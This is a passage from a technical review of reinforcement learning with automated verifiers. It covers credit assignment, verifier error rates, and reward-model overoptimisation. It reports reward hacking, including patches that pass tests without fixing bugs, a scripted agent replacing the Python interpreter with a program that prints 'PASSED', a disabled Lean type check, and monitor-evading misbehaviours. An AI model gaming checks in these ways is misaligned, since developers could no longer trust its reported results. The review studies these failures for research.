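The limit applies to each attempt, and companies can run a great many attempts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, describes more than 100 million over four weeks on 10,500 GPUs. Some of Beam's rewards have more than two levels, but 100 million pass-or-fail scores would hold at most 12.5 megabytes of information, and the model has about 501 billion parameters. Reflection still found that capabilities kept improving as it spent more on this training, with no sign of a plateau. The most likely explanation is that the model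 had already learned most of what it needed from text, and the scores only had to indicate which of its existing ways of working to favour. This requires far less information than teaching the model mathematics from nothing.

### Noise and bias

The errors so far have been noise, which is random in direction and averages out over many attempts. A *bias* is an error in the same direction every time, so more attempts make its effect more certain.

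Suppose a policy can answer a math problem with a whole-number answer in two ways. One is a valid derivation, which is long and gives the right answer 70 percent of the time. The other is an invalid shortcut, which checks the first few cases and assumes that the pattern continues, but gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. If the policy uses each method half the time, the average score is 0.75, so the average advantage before scaling is +0.05 for the shortcut and −0.05 for the derivation. After about 150 attempts with each method, the gap would pass the two-standard-error test, and training would reliably favor the invalid method.

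The shortcut differs from the flawed step in the earlier example, which succeeded less often than the sound one. Training sometimes rewards the flawed step but discourages it on average, while it encourages the shortcut on average because the shortcut produces more right answers. Karpathy's wrong turns could be of either kind, depending on whether they are more common in successes than in failures.

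The formula correctly estimates how each method affects the score, so there is a bias only if the designer wants valid reasoning. Højmark and colleagues describe a similar failure outside reinforcement learning: a program for diagnosing pneumonia learned to recognise which hospital had taken the X-ray. Training it on more X-rays from the same hospitals would only have strengthened this tendency.

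Whether training favours a shortcut also depends on how well the policy's other methods work. If the derivation improved until it worked 90 percent of the time, the shortcut would have a negative advantage and start to disappear. So the risk is greatest on problems where the policy can easily guess the answer but struggles to solve the problem properly. A shortcut can also spread early in training and then become rarer as the model improves, provided the model still tries the valid method often enough to get better at it.

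### When a total is enough

Two theoretical results seem to disagree about how much information is lost by scoring only the end. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that under certain conditions outcome supervision needs only modestly more data than process supervision. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves that for some tasks outcome supervision needs exponentially more.

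In the first paper, the learner has a fixed collection of attempts. Each step earned some reward, but only the total for each attempt was recorded. The method fits a function that assigns a reward to every step, so that the sums come as close as possible to the recorded totals. This is like working out supermarket prices from receipts that list the items but print only the total, which is possible with many receipts that have different mixtures of items.

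With the fitted rewards, the error in judging a policy π is at most a constant times

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{sa}}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

H is the number of steps and n is the number of recorded attempts. |𝓡| is the number of candidate reward functions, one of which must be the true one, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. If tasks become twice as long, keeping the bound on the error constant takes eight times as many attempts. That is a large increase, but far from exponential growth.

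The remaining term, C_sa, measures how well the records cover what π does. It is the largest ratio between how often π takes some action in some situation and how often the recorded attempts did. Earlier analyses used the same ratio for whole attempts, which can be far larger, but Jia and colleagues proved that the ratio for single steps is enough. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. If the records contain random choices and π always takes the first option, then π takes each of its actions twice as often as the records do, so C_sa is 2. But its complete sequence of 20 choices appears in only about one recorded attempt in a million, so the ratio for whole attempts is about a million.

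For a language model, though, researchers usually define the situation as the prompt plus all the text so far. Two attempts that differ in their first token then have no later situations in common, and by the last token, the ratio for one situation equals the ratio for the whole attempt. In the 20-step example, the ratio rises from 2 to about a million. The theorem still holds, but it loses its advantage over the older analyses unless researchers can describe situations more coarsely. The bound may still be useful if the policy stays close to the one that produced the records.

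Chen and colleagues study a learner that must gather its own attempts. Their algorithm's data requirement also grows with H³, if the task is easy enough to cover and the learner's models can represent the relevant values. But they also construct a two-step task whose reward depends on d hidden numbers. Known methods need about d²/ε² attempts to get within ε of the best policy when there is a reward after each step, but if only the total is given, the number of attempts any method needs grows exponentially with d.

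Even two steps can be this hard, because adding their rewards together can hide what each reward shows. Here is a simpler made-up example. A lock has 20 switches, and the agent sets all of them at once. The first step gives one point for each correct switch. The second gives one point for each wrong switch, or 20 points if every switch is correct. An agent that sees both rewards can change one switch at a time, watch the first reward rise or fall, and open the lock in about 20 tries. An agent that sees only the total gets 20 points for every setting except the right one, which gives 40. With 1,048,576 possible settings, it needs about half a million tries on average.

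This also resolves the apparent contradiction. Random attempts at the lock include the right setting only about once in a million, so C_sa is huge and the first theorem does not guarantee easy learning. If one recorded attempt in ten had the right setting, the learner could identify it from the totals almost immediately. Learning from final scores takes few attempts when good ones already turn up fairly often, but it can take impractically many when the learner has to find them from nothing.

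Models that have learned from large amounts of text are often in the first position, which helps to explain DeepSeek-R1's success. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) examines the boundary in artificial games where a model should switch to a different action after its own failures. When the number of groups containing a success stayed below a threshold, GRPO reinforced the model's existing habit. Above the threshold, the model discovered the switch and generalised it across different rules. The proposed reason is that every success strengthens one shared mechanism, whichever rule it came from. This kind of generalisation could make up for never seeing the same text twice. But the main experiments covered only these games, and the researchers could not yet run the same training on an ordinary pre-trained language model.

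Both theorems apply to algorithms designed to learn as much as possible from the data, not to GRPO. Jia and colleagues suggest that any gap between outcome and process supervision in practice probably comes from weaknesses in today's algorithms.

In the theorems, "process supervision" also has a narrow meaning: revealing step rewards that are assumed to add up to the total. When a program checks only the final answer, every step except the last has a reward of zero, so revealing the step rewards would add nothing. Someone who marks a line of algebra as valid or invalid supplies information that the total doesn't contain. The guarantees therefore address noise in assigning credit but don't protect against the invalid shortcut.

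### What a step's score should measure

A trainer who wants to score individual steps can reward each one with the chance of success after it (its Q-value). Jia and colleagues prove that this can lead to worse results, but that it is always safe to reward a step with its advantage, which is the change in the chance of success.

A small example shows why. A policy first chooses route A or route B with equal probability. Route B succeeds 90 percent of the time, whatever the policy does next. On route A, the policy must choose again between an option that always succeeds and one that always fails, and it currently picks at random. The best plan is to take route A and then the option that always succeeds.

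Scoring by Q gives route A 0.5 for the first step and 1 for the second, a total of 1.5. Route B gets 0.9 twice, a total of 1.8. Training would therefore choose route B, the worse plan, because Q counts a promising position again at every step the policy spends in it. The advantage compares each step with the policy's average chance of success before it, which is 0.7 at the start. Route A gets −0.2 and then +0.5, a total of +0.3, and route B gets +0.2 and then 0. Advantages rank the routes correctly because they add up to the final score minus a fixed starting value, so maximising them also maximises the score.

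The example assumes exact values. A trainer has to estimate them, and the noise described above comes back in those estimates.

### When the log can't settle the sign

Reading the log of an attempt may not be enough to work out which steps deserve credit. Zhang proves that if text logs leave out something that influenced both a step and the result, it may be impossible to tell from them even whether the step helped or harmed, however many logs there are.

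Suppose an agent maintains a web service whose stored data are stale half the time. The agent sees a warning light and restarts the service exactly when the data are stale, but the log doesn't record the light. Every attempt succeeds. The two worlds below would produce identical logs.

| | Stale, restart | Stale, no restart | Fresh, restart | Fresh, no restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it appear in the logs? | Yes | Never | Never | Yes |
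| World 1 | Success | Failure | Success | Success |
| World 2 | Success | Success | Failure | Success |

In World 1, an agent that always restarted would succeed every time, and one that never restarted would succeed half the time, so the average effect of restarting is +1/2. In World 2, the success rates are reversed, and the effect is −1/2. The two worlds differ only in cases that never occur, so no analysis of the logs can tell them apart. More logs wouldn't help, and neither would a more intelligent reader, unless it had other information about the service.

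The proof holds only if the agent's action depends on something missing from the text. In ordinary training, a language model's next action depends only on the text it has and random sampling. If the log contains everything the model saw, then only chance determines which action follows a given text, as in a randomised trial, and enough attempts will show which action is better. The result therefore applies more directly to AI judges that read an incomplete log afterwards, and to training on attempts by people or other systems that had information the log omits, and it does not show a flaw in the policy gradient. Even in ordinary training, though, the same text rarely occurs twice, so the comparison between actions may never happen.

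A trainer can measure a step's effect directly by restoring the exact situation before it, trying the original action and an alternative, and letting both attempts continue under the same conditions. Zhang also proves that this comparison gives an unbiased estimate of the effect. Restoring the situation is often hard, because feeding the earlier text back into a model doesn't restore the files, programs and websites that the agent had changed, and some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. The method also requires many runs. Twenty continuations for each of two actions at each of 64 turns comes to 2,560 partial attempts, and 20 are enough to detect only a gap of 0.3 or more.

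A step has no single true credit that a more careful method could find, because its credit depends on the alternative it is compared with and on the policy that finishes the attempt. The same first move may have negative credit early in training, when the model can't yet follow it up, and positive credit later, when it can.

### Which traits become more common

For many purposes, developers don't need to know how much credit a particular step deserves. They may care more about whether a habit, such as checking work or exploiting a weak test, will spread during a training run. Apollo Research and co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research designed Trait Selection Decomposition for this kind of question. Most discussion of why traits spread has been qualitative, and the researchers want to measure training pressures to give a shared basis for testing competing explanations. If researchers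 can identify the pressure that makes a misaligned trait more common, developers can try to remove the cause.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* derives a simple equation for a similar account, borrowing from population genetics. Let π now stand for the fraction of attempts that show a behaviour. Let g be the behaviour's selective advantage, meaning how much higher those attempts score on average than the others, measured in standard deviations within a group. The behaviour's average advantage under GRPO is then g(1 − π), and that of the alternatives is −gπ. Each is pushed in proportion to how often it occurs as well as to its advantage, so the log-odds L of the behaviour change at the rate

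$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\,\pi(1-\pi),$$

where κη is a constant that depends on the training set-up. Behaviours with a positive g spread, those with a negative g shrink, and those with a g of zero stay roughly as common as they were. The next table applies the equation to the examples above, giving growth in units of κη.

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Success with it | Success without it | g | Growth |
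|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound step | 50% | 60% | 30% | +0.60 | 0.30 |
| Same step when rare | 1% | 60% | 30% | +0.65 | 0.013 |
| Useless detour | 50% | 45% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Invalid shortcut | 50% | 80% | 70% | +0.23 | 0.12 |

The updates to the useless detour cancel out, so training doesn't remove it unless length or wasted effort lowers the score. The second row shows how much the starting point matters. The rare sound step has a slightly larger selective advantage than the common one, but its log-odds grow about 23 times more slowly.

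Reflection measured π and g from a few dozen groups at the start of training and fitted κη on one completed run. A related equation for the reward itself then predicted how much each part of the reward would rise across 318 runs. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the actual gains, compared with 0.46 for a simpler prediction based only on the best result the model could reach in several tries. This is impressive for an equation with one fitted constant, but it concerns gains in reward. For behaviours, Reflection reports that the equation correctly forecast whether particular misbehaviours would grow or shrink under different reward functions. It used the forecasts to design changes that reduced rigid templates and unnecessary formatting, which are mild faults and easier to detect than dishonest reasoning would be.

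*Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) explains where the comparison with natural selection fails. A model has no genes and doesn't reproduce. Training can create new behaviours, and because behaviours share the same weights, encouraging one can change another. Beam's equation treats each behaviour separately, so it would not account for such side effects.

*Fixed or just hidden?* also uses selection theory to predict what happens when developers penalise a misbehaviour that a monitor can detect. Versions that escape the monitor are rare at first, so the penalty may appear to work for some time before those versions spread. Beam's equation gives an idea of how long that could take. With g held constant, a behaviour that starts in one attempt in 10,000 takes about 90 times as long to reach half of all attempts as one that starts in one in 100. A sample of a few dozen groups at the start of training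 would probably miss the rarer behaviour, so the growth forecast from that sample would be zero.

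## How often answer checkers, test suites and AI judges are wrong

The theory takes a verifier's error rates as given. Researchers measure them with static audits, which count how often the verifier disagrees with more careful verdicts from people, stronger models or extra tests on a fixed set of outputs. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of verifier errors and sorts the errors by source. The reference answer may be wrong, the software may extract the wrong part of a response, the check may fail, or the policy may be able to tamper with the check.

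Audits usually report *recall* and *precision*. Recall is the share of right answers that the verifier accepts, so a recall of 0.9 means a false-negative rate of 10 percent. Precision is the share of accepted answers that are right.

### Answer checkers

A rule-based answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference. It mostly errs by rejecting correct answers, because an answer can be written in more ways than the rules cover. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) gives the example of a geometry problem with the reference answer π/4. The model answered 45°, which is the same angle, and the checker marked it wrong.

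Huang and colleagues tested three popular rule-based checkers on four mathematics datasets, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard. Two people checked 1,000 of those verdicts and agreed with nearly all. Precision was about 0.99 or higher throughout. Recall averaged between 0.86 and 0.93, depending on the checker, and fell as low as 0.78 on a harder dataset. On general science questions, where answers are more varied, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Recall was also lower for answers from stronger models. They suggest this is because only strong models solve the complicated problems whose answers the rules can't interpret.

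*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 responses that a checker had marked wrong and found that 87,000 of them, or 38.5 percent, were right. A response counted as right only if two AI models both marked it correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one mistake. The most common cause of these wrong rejections was ordinary words in the answer, followed by formatting and by differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

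The share of right answers that the checker rejected is probably much lower than 38.5 percent. The model made four attempts at each of more than 250,000 problems, or over a million responses. If the checker accepted nearly all the responses that the 38.5 percent figure doesn't cover, it wrongly rejected only about 10 percent of the right answers, which agrees well with Huang and colleagues.

Answer checkers differ widely in how often they accept a correct answer written in a different form. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote reference answers in ways guaranteed to preserve their meaning and gave them to four widely used checkers. One accepted 95.2 percent of them and another only 53.8 percent. These aren't error rates for real responses, since a model may rarely write its answers in the forms that the checkers reject.

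Xin also found that one checker gave false positives. It accepted every answer that was off by one when the right answer was 10,000 or more, and rejected every such answer when the right answer was smaller. Its rounding tolerance is proportional to the size of the answer, so it accepts an error of one part in 10,000 as rounding. Restricting problems to whole-number answers, as *DAPO* did, would not prevent this.

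### Test suites

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and checks the results. It can't try every input, so a wrong program passes if it fails only on inputs the suite leaves out. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems. Gupta and Joshi report that when Liu and colleagues gave it 80 times as many tests, models' measured success rates fell by up to 29 percent.

Coding agents work on larger tasks, often in the style of SWE-bench. The agent gets a real bug report from an open-source project and has to change the code. It succeeds if the changed code passes hidden tests taken from the developers' own fix, called the *reference patch*.

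Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured how many of these test suites accept a patch that doesn't fix the bug. The audit used 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a version of SWE-bench that engineers had screened for quality. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4 saw the bug report, some of the tests and the start of the reference patch, then tried to write patches that passed without fixing the bug. It succeeded on 11 tasks, or 22.4 percent. One of its patches set up encryption only for the exact file names used in the test. Gupta and Joshi give the rate as 28.5 percent, from an earlier version of the audit that counted 14 successes. Rajan has since removed three of those because the supposed exploit was the real fix.

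With a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, the rate rose to 57.8 percent. It was 32.0 percent when the same attacker couldn't see the reference patch, which is closer to a model's situation in training. These figures count any difference in behaviour from the reference patch, so some of the attacker's patches may be valid alternatives. On 21.8 percent of tasks, the stronger attacker's patch behaved differently from the reference patch on a case that the bug report described.

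*TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 attempts that had passed the tests of five coding benchmarks. These were ordinary attempts rather than attacks on the tests, so they show what agents normally submit. For each attempt, an AI agent looked for requirements in the task description that the code might break, and wrote tests for them. A failed test counted against the attempt only if the reference solution passed it and a second AI agent agreed that the description required the tested behaviour. By this standard, 34.4 percent of the passing attempts were wrong.

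| Benchmark | Passing attempts | Share that broke a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 805 | 7.6% |
| SkillsBench | 55 | 18.2% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 751 | 29.2% |
| DeepSWE | 2,848 | 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon | 28 | 53.6% |

The overall rate mostly reflects DeepSWE; for the other four benchmarks combined, it is 18.6 percent. DeepSWE's high rate is surprising because its designers wrote their tests from scratch to avoid the weaknesses of tests taken from old fixes.

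Each of these failures counts as one wrong attempt, though some are much worse than others. In one DeepSWE task, the test checked only that one compressed file was smaller than another, and a patch passed by cutting off the end of the file, which ruined it. Another patch failed only in the unusual case where a program assigns a list to a reversed slice of itself.

Rajan also examined DeepSWE, checking 1,344 passing patches from five leading models, and confirmed only 12 (0.9 percent) as wrong. The two audits used somewhat different models, tasks and versions of the benchmark, but most of the gap between their results probably comes from what they counted. In Rajan's first step, 542 patches (40 percent) behaved differently from the reference on a requirement stated in the instructions, which is close to the figure from Yao and colleagues. Two AI reviewers then agreed that 47 of these were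 wrong, and a stricter AI review confirmed 12, called 20 harmless and was unsure about 15; no person labelled the cases. Around two in five passing patches therefore seem to differ from the reference on something the instructions mention, but the share that a developer would call wrong could be far lower.

Rajan's audit of training data is more directly relevant to reinforcement learning. The makers of an open coding agent trained it on attempts they kept because the tests passed. Rajan ran 873 of these whose patches differed from the reference, and an AI reviewer judged 6.9 percent of them wrong. The rate was 5.4 percent in a second training set and 2.3 percent in a third, which was sampled differently.

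Test suites also reject correct programs. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model could not solve reliably. Engineers found serious flaws in 59.4 percent of them. In one, the tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used any other name failed. In another, the description covered one bug but the tests covered three, because the original developers had fixed all three together. OpenAI had picked these tasks because its model struggled with them, so 59.4 percent is not the rate for the whole benchmark. The flawed tasks make up about 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks, and the tasks OpenAI didn't review may include more.

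The successor, SWE-bench Pro, has similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of its tasks are broken, and explains that developers write tests to confirm one particular change, so the tests often don't suit other ways of solving the problem. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of the benchmark's 731 tasks. In 403 of these, the main defect was a kind that makes correct work fail. In 56, it gave away part of the solution or let incomplete work pass.

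These counts conflict with the common view, shared by Gupta and Joshi, that tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. Part of the conflict comes from how the auditors chose their samples. Yao and colleagues examined only passing attempts, so they could find only false positives, while OpenAI, in its first audit, selected tasks that its model often failed. To compare false positive and false negative rates fairly, auditors would need to check both the passes and the failures carefully in one set of attempts.

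Good tests are also useless if an agent can bypass them. Dan and colleagues found that the original SWE-bench Pro set-up ran its tests in the same environment the agent had just used. A scripted agent got full marks without fixing anything, by replacing the Python interpreter with a program that printed "PASSED".

### AI judges

An AI judge is a language model that marks a response right or wrong, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. It can recognise that 45° and π/4 are the same angle, but it can also accept wrong answers that any rule-based checker would reject.

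Gupta and Joshi collected the rates below from several studies. The last column is *Youden's index*, which is one minus the sum of the two error rates. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information.

| Verifier and material | False positives | False negatives | Youden's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| AI judge, MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
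| AceMath-7B reward model, artificially corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |
| Weak AI judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak AI judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |

Most of the AI judges tend to accept answers, but the AceMath model strongly tends to reject them. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports another exception. On a set of 168 answers, verifiers trained for the task agreed with the correct verdict less than 90 percent of the time, mainly because they rejected right answers, while Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, reached 92 percent. With so few answers, the difference could be only a handful of cases.

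More seriously, some judges approve responses with almost nothing in them. According to Gupta and Joshi, Zhao and colleagues gave judges a single symbol, such as a colon, or a stock opening phrase, such as "Thought Process:", in place of an answer. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted these 80.6 percent of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8 percent, GPT-4o 14.6 percent and o1 6.0 percent.

Huang and colleagues ran a similar test with 13 kinds of worthless answer to 471 problems. One small judge, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accepted near-empty answers such as a single bracket 44 percent of the time, and answers worded as explanations 78 percent of the time. The easily fooled judges write out reasoning before their verdict, and Huang and colleagues suggest that a misleading answer can steer that reasoning. Two versions of a verifier called xVerify, which gives its verdict directly, were fooled at most about 1 percent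 of the time on the main kinds of attack.

Zhao and colleagues fooled Qwen2.5-72B about two-thirds of the time, but Huang and colleagues fooled it only about 1 percent of the time. The two studies used different worthless answers and may also have worded their instructions to the model differently. The prompt Huang and colleagues give for such judges includes an instruction to reject nonsense such as random strings. An AI judge's error rate therefore applies to a particular model with a particular prompt, and a developer who changes the prompt should measure the error rate again.

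Adding more AI judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Kohli in which the verdicts of nine leading models were worth about as much as two independent votes.

### Wrong references and formal proofs

When a checker compares responses with a wrong reference, it accepts the wrong answer that matches and rejects the right one. Gupta and Joshi report wrong reference solutions for 11 percent of HumanEval's problems. They also cite Zhu and Kang, who found annotation errors in 62 percent of a sample of tasks that ask for database queries. Zhu and Kang also collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, and found that 16.4 percent were right but had been rejected because the references were incomplete or the comparison had failed.

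A formal proof can be valid and still not solve the original problem. In a language such as Lean, a small program called the kernel checks every step, so an accepted proof establishes the statement exactly as written. But somebody has to translate the original problem into that statement, and the kernel can't check whether the translation is faithful. For example, suppose the translated theorem is about every number that is both greater than 5 and less than 3. There are no such numbers, so the theorem is true whatever it concludes, and a policy could prove it without doing any of the intended mathematics.

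Gupta and Joshi describe an audit by Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman that reported 4,833 problems in five benchmarks. Some were empty statements, which make a task too easy, and others were statements that nobody could prove. Automatic translation adds further errors. In *JURY-RL*, a system that translates answers into Lean before proving them, about 15 percent of the accepted answers were wrong. The software around Lean's proof-checking kernel can also fail. Rajan reports a task that accepted a Lean proof after an attacker had switched off the kernel's type check. A formal proof is still much stronger evidence than a few passed tests if the statement has been carefully checked and the set-up is secure, but both conditions take work.

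### Why the errors lean one way or the other

Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether a verifier tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether it is a rule, a test suite or a model. Much of this follows from the difference between necessary and sufficient conditions for correctness. Matching a correct reference is sufficient but not necessary, so a check that requires a match rejects right answers that take another form. Test suites accept some incorrect programs because passing a few well-chosen tests is necessary but not sufficient. A test that demands something unnecessary, such as the name `get_annotation`, also rejects correct work.

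Some checkers fail in ways that are unusual for their type. Gupta and Joshi cite a study by Helff and colleagues in which models had to find a general rule for sorting examples into classes. The checker was a fixed program, but it checked only the resulting labels, which can be correct even when the model hasn't found a correct rule. Models could pass by listing a label for each example, and one did so on up to 74 percent of the hard tasks.

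Who writes a check matters because people and models tend to build their own assumptions into it. Rajan asked a language model to write extra tests that would catch the wrong patches, then ran each test on the reference patch. The reference patch failed 61.9 percent of the 105 tests that gave a clear result. Some tests contained mistakes such as a wrong file path, and one required the opposite of the function's documented behavior. Adding these tests unchecked would have replaced false positives with false negatives.

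### What a fixed set of outputs can't show

During training the policy's outputs change, and a verifier can become less reliable even if nobody alters it. Suppose a verifier accepts 5 percent of wrong answers and rejects 10 percent of right ones. If half of all attempts are right, about 5 percent of the accepted attempts are wrong. If only one attempt in 20 is right, the share is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{0.95 \times 0.05 + 0.05 \times 0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

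More than half of the apparent successes on a very hard task can be false, even if the verifier seemed accurate on easier ones. GRPO also gives each success its largest advantage on very hard tasks.

A verifier's error rates can also change with the strength of the model it judges and the difficulty of the problem. Gupta and Joshi cite Zhou and colleagues, who studied a verifier that judges answers without a reference answer. It rejected 68 percent of the wrong answers from weak models but only 17 percent of those from strong ones, probably because strong models make more plausible mistakes. It also rejected 49 percent of right answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6 percent for the easiest quarter. The weak and strong models were different models, not one model at different stages of training. Gupta and Joshi say that nobody has directly measured during reinforcement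 learning whether static audits underestimate how often a policy produces errors it can exploit.

An average error rate also doesn't show whether errors occur together. *Noise-corrected GRPO* assumes that errors are random and independent, but a checker that can't read one way of writing an answer will reject every attempt that uses it. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures within groups of eight attempts, whereas independent failures would have a correlation of zero. Some of this correlation may only reflect how hard the problems were.

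Finally, a judge's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it resists unusual ones. Huang and colleagues trained a small AI judge to give better verdicts, and on difficult cases its precision improved and its recall rose from 0.49 to 0.62. But it also accepted 35 percent of worthless answers with a misleading opening, up from 22 percent before training. An audit of ordinary answers would have shown only the improvement, because few of those answers contained strings that could fool the judge.

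## What happens when models are trained on faulty scores

To study how a verifier's errors affect training, researchers need to know both the true reward and the faulty score, so they usually introduce the errors themselves.

### Optimising against a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the classic experiment of this kind at OpenAI, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge every response would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human preferences. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of responses, and the researchers trained smaller proxy models (3 million to 3 billion parameters) to imitate its choices. They then optimised a policy against a proxy and tracked the gold score without using it in the optimisation.

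They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gold score R followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

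In both formulas, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce the gain. Each method has its own α and β. The first curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β). The second peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and bends down more gently. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

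Larger proxies and more training data both led to higher gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same. This is evidence against the idea that a more capable model always exploits a proxy more, but it is weak because there were only two sizes and both policies could only write responses.

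Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably raise the gold score at any given distance of the policy from its starting point. A stronger penalty made the policy settle sooner, which had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

The problem persists without a separate reward model. Some methods train the policy directly on preference data, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve fits them too. The paper used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality.

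How far it is safe to optimise depends on how much data the proxy has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved for a simplified model that the gain in true reward can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where K is the KL divergence that the policy may spend, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards and p is the share of possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K passes roughly log(pM), more optimisation buys nothing and risks a loss. They repeated the gold-model experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and the peak gold score grew roughly in line with √log M. If the peak is simply proportional to that, 500 times as much data raises it by only about 40 percent. Growth in line with log M fitted almost as well in several of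 the tests, and the experiment selected among sampled responses without training a policy, so the exact formula is less secure than the steeply diminishing returns.

### Why random errors mostly slow training

The effect of random errors is easier to work out for a pass-or-fail checker. Suppose it randomly accepts a fraction a of wrong attempts and rejects a fraction b of right ones. A right attempt then scores 1 − b on average, and a wrong one scores a. The difference between these averages is Youden's index, J = 1 − a − b.

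If a fraction c of all attempts are right, the average score is a + Jc. Subtracting this baseline gives the average advantages:

$$\text{right: } (1-b)-(a+Jc)=J(1-c) \qquad\qquad \text{wrong: } a-(a+Jc)=-Jc$$

A perfect checker would give right attempts 1 − c and wrong ones −c, so random errors multiply both values by J. As long as J is positive, training still makes right attempts more likely and wrong ones less likely.

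This holds even when most of the rewarded attempts are wrong. Suppose a model solves 2 percent of its tasks, and the checker has 5 percent false positives and 20 percent false negatives, so J is 0.75. The average score is then 0.065. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, every accepted attempt gets an advantage of +0.935 and every rejected one gets −0.065.

| | Attempts | Accepted | Rejected | Total push |
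|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 20 | 16 | 4 | +14.7 |
| Wrong | 980 | 49 | 931 | −14.7 |

About three-quarters of the accepted attempts (49 of 65) are wrong. But the 931 rejected wrong attempts outweigh the 49 accepted ones, and the net push toward correct answers is exactly 0.75 times what a perfect checker would give.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the slowdown worse. The errors raise the standard deviation from 0.14 to about 0.25, so the gap between the average advantages of right and wrong attempts falls from 7.1 to 3.0. Training therefore starts at about 43 percent of the speed it would have with error-free scores. It is also erratic. With eight attempts per group, about 42 percent of groups contain an accepted attempt, and in 71 percent of those, every accepted attempt is wrong. Most individual updates that have any effect therefore reinforce only wrong answers, and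 training favours right answers only when averaged over many groups.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turned this argument into an equation for how the share of right attempts changes during training. In its simplest form, with one kind of right attempt and one kind of wrong attempt, it is

$$\frac{dc}{dt} = \eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma}\,c^2(1-c)^2,$$

where η is the learning rate and σ is now the standard deviation of the scores. The sign of J decides everything about the direction: c rises towards 1 if J is positive, stays put if J is zero and falls towards 0 if J is negative. They summarise the case of positive J as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the final result without changing it.

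The experiments used Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and about 10,000 Python problems. A program flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. Each setting had five training runs of 1,410 steps. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 percent of separate validation problems.

| J | False positives | False negatives | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
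| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The results fit the prediction about direction very well. The claim that noise in the scores changes how fast a model learns, but not where it ends up, is less certain. The models trained with noisy scores were still behind when the runs ended, and Rad and colleagues say they can't tell where longer runs would have finished.

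The two rows with J = 0.3 show that false positives do more harm than false negatives at the same J. The paper connects this to how fast errors vanish late in training, but that part of its theory predicts better results from the checker without false negatives, which did worse here. The factor J/σ explains the result better. When a model solves 13 percent of problems, a checker with many false negatives scores nearly all attempts 0, so σ is small and GRPO magnifies the few successes. By the formula, the signal is then about 2.3 times as strong as with false positives at the same J.

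A KL penalty changes the predicted final result. Training settles where the penalty balances the reward, so a weaker signal leads to lower final accuracy. The penalty also prevents total collapse when J is negative.

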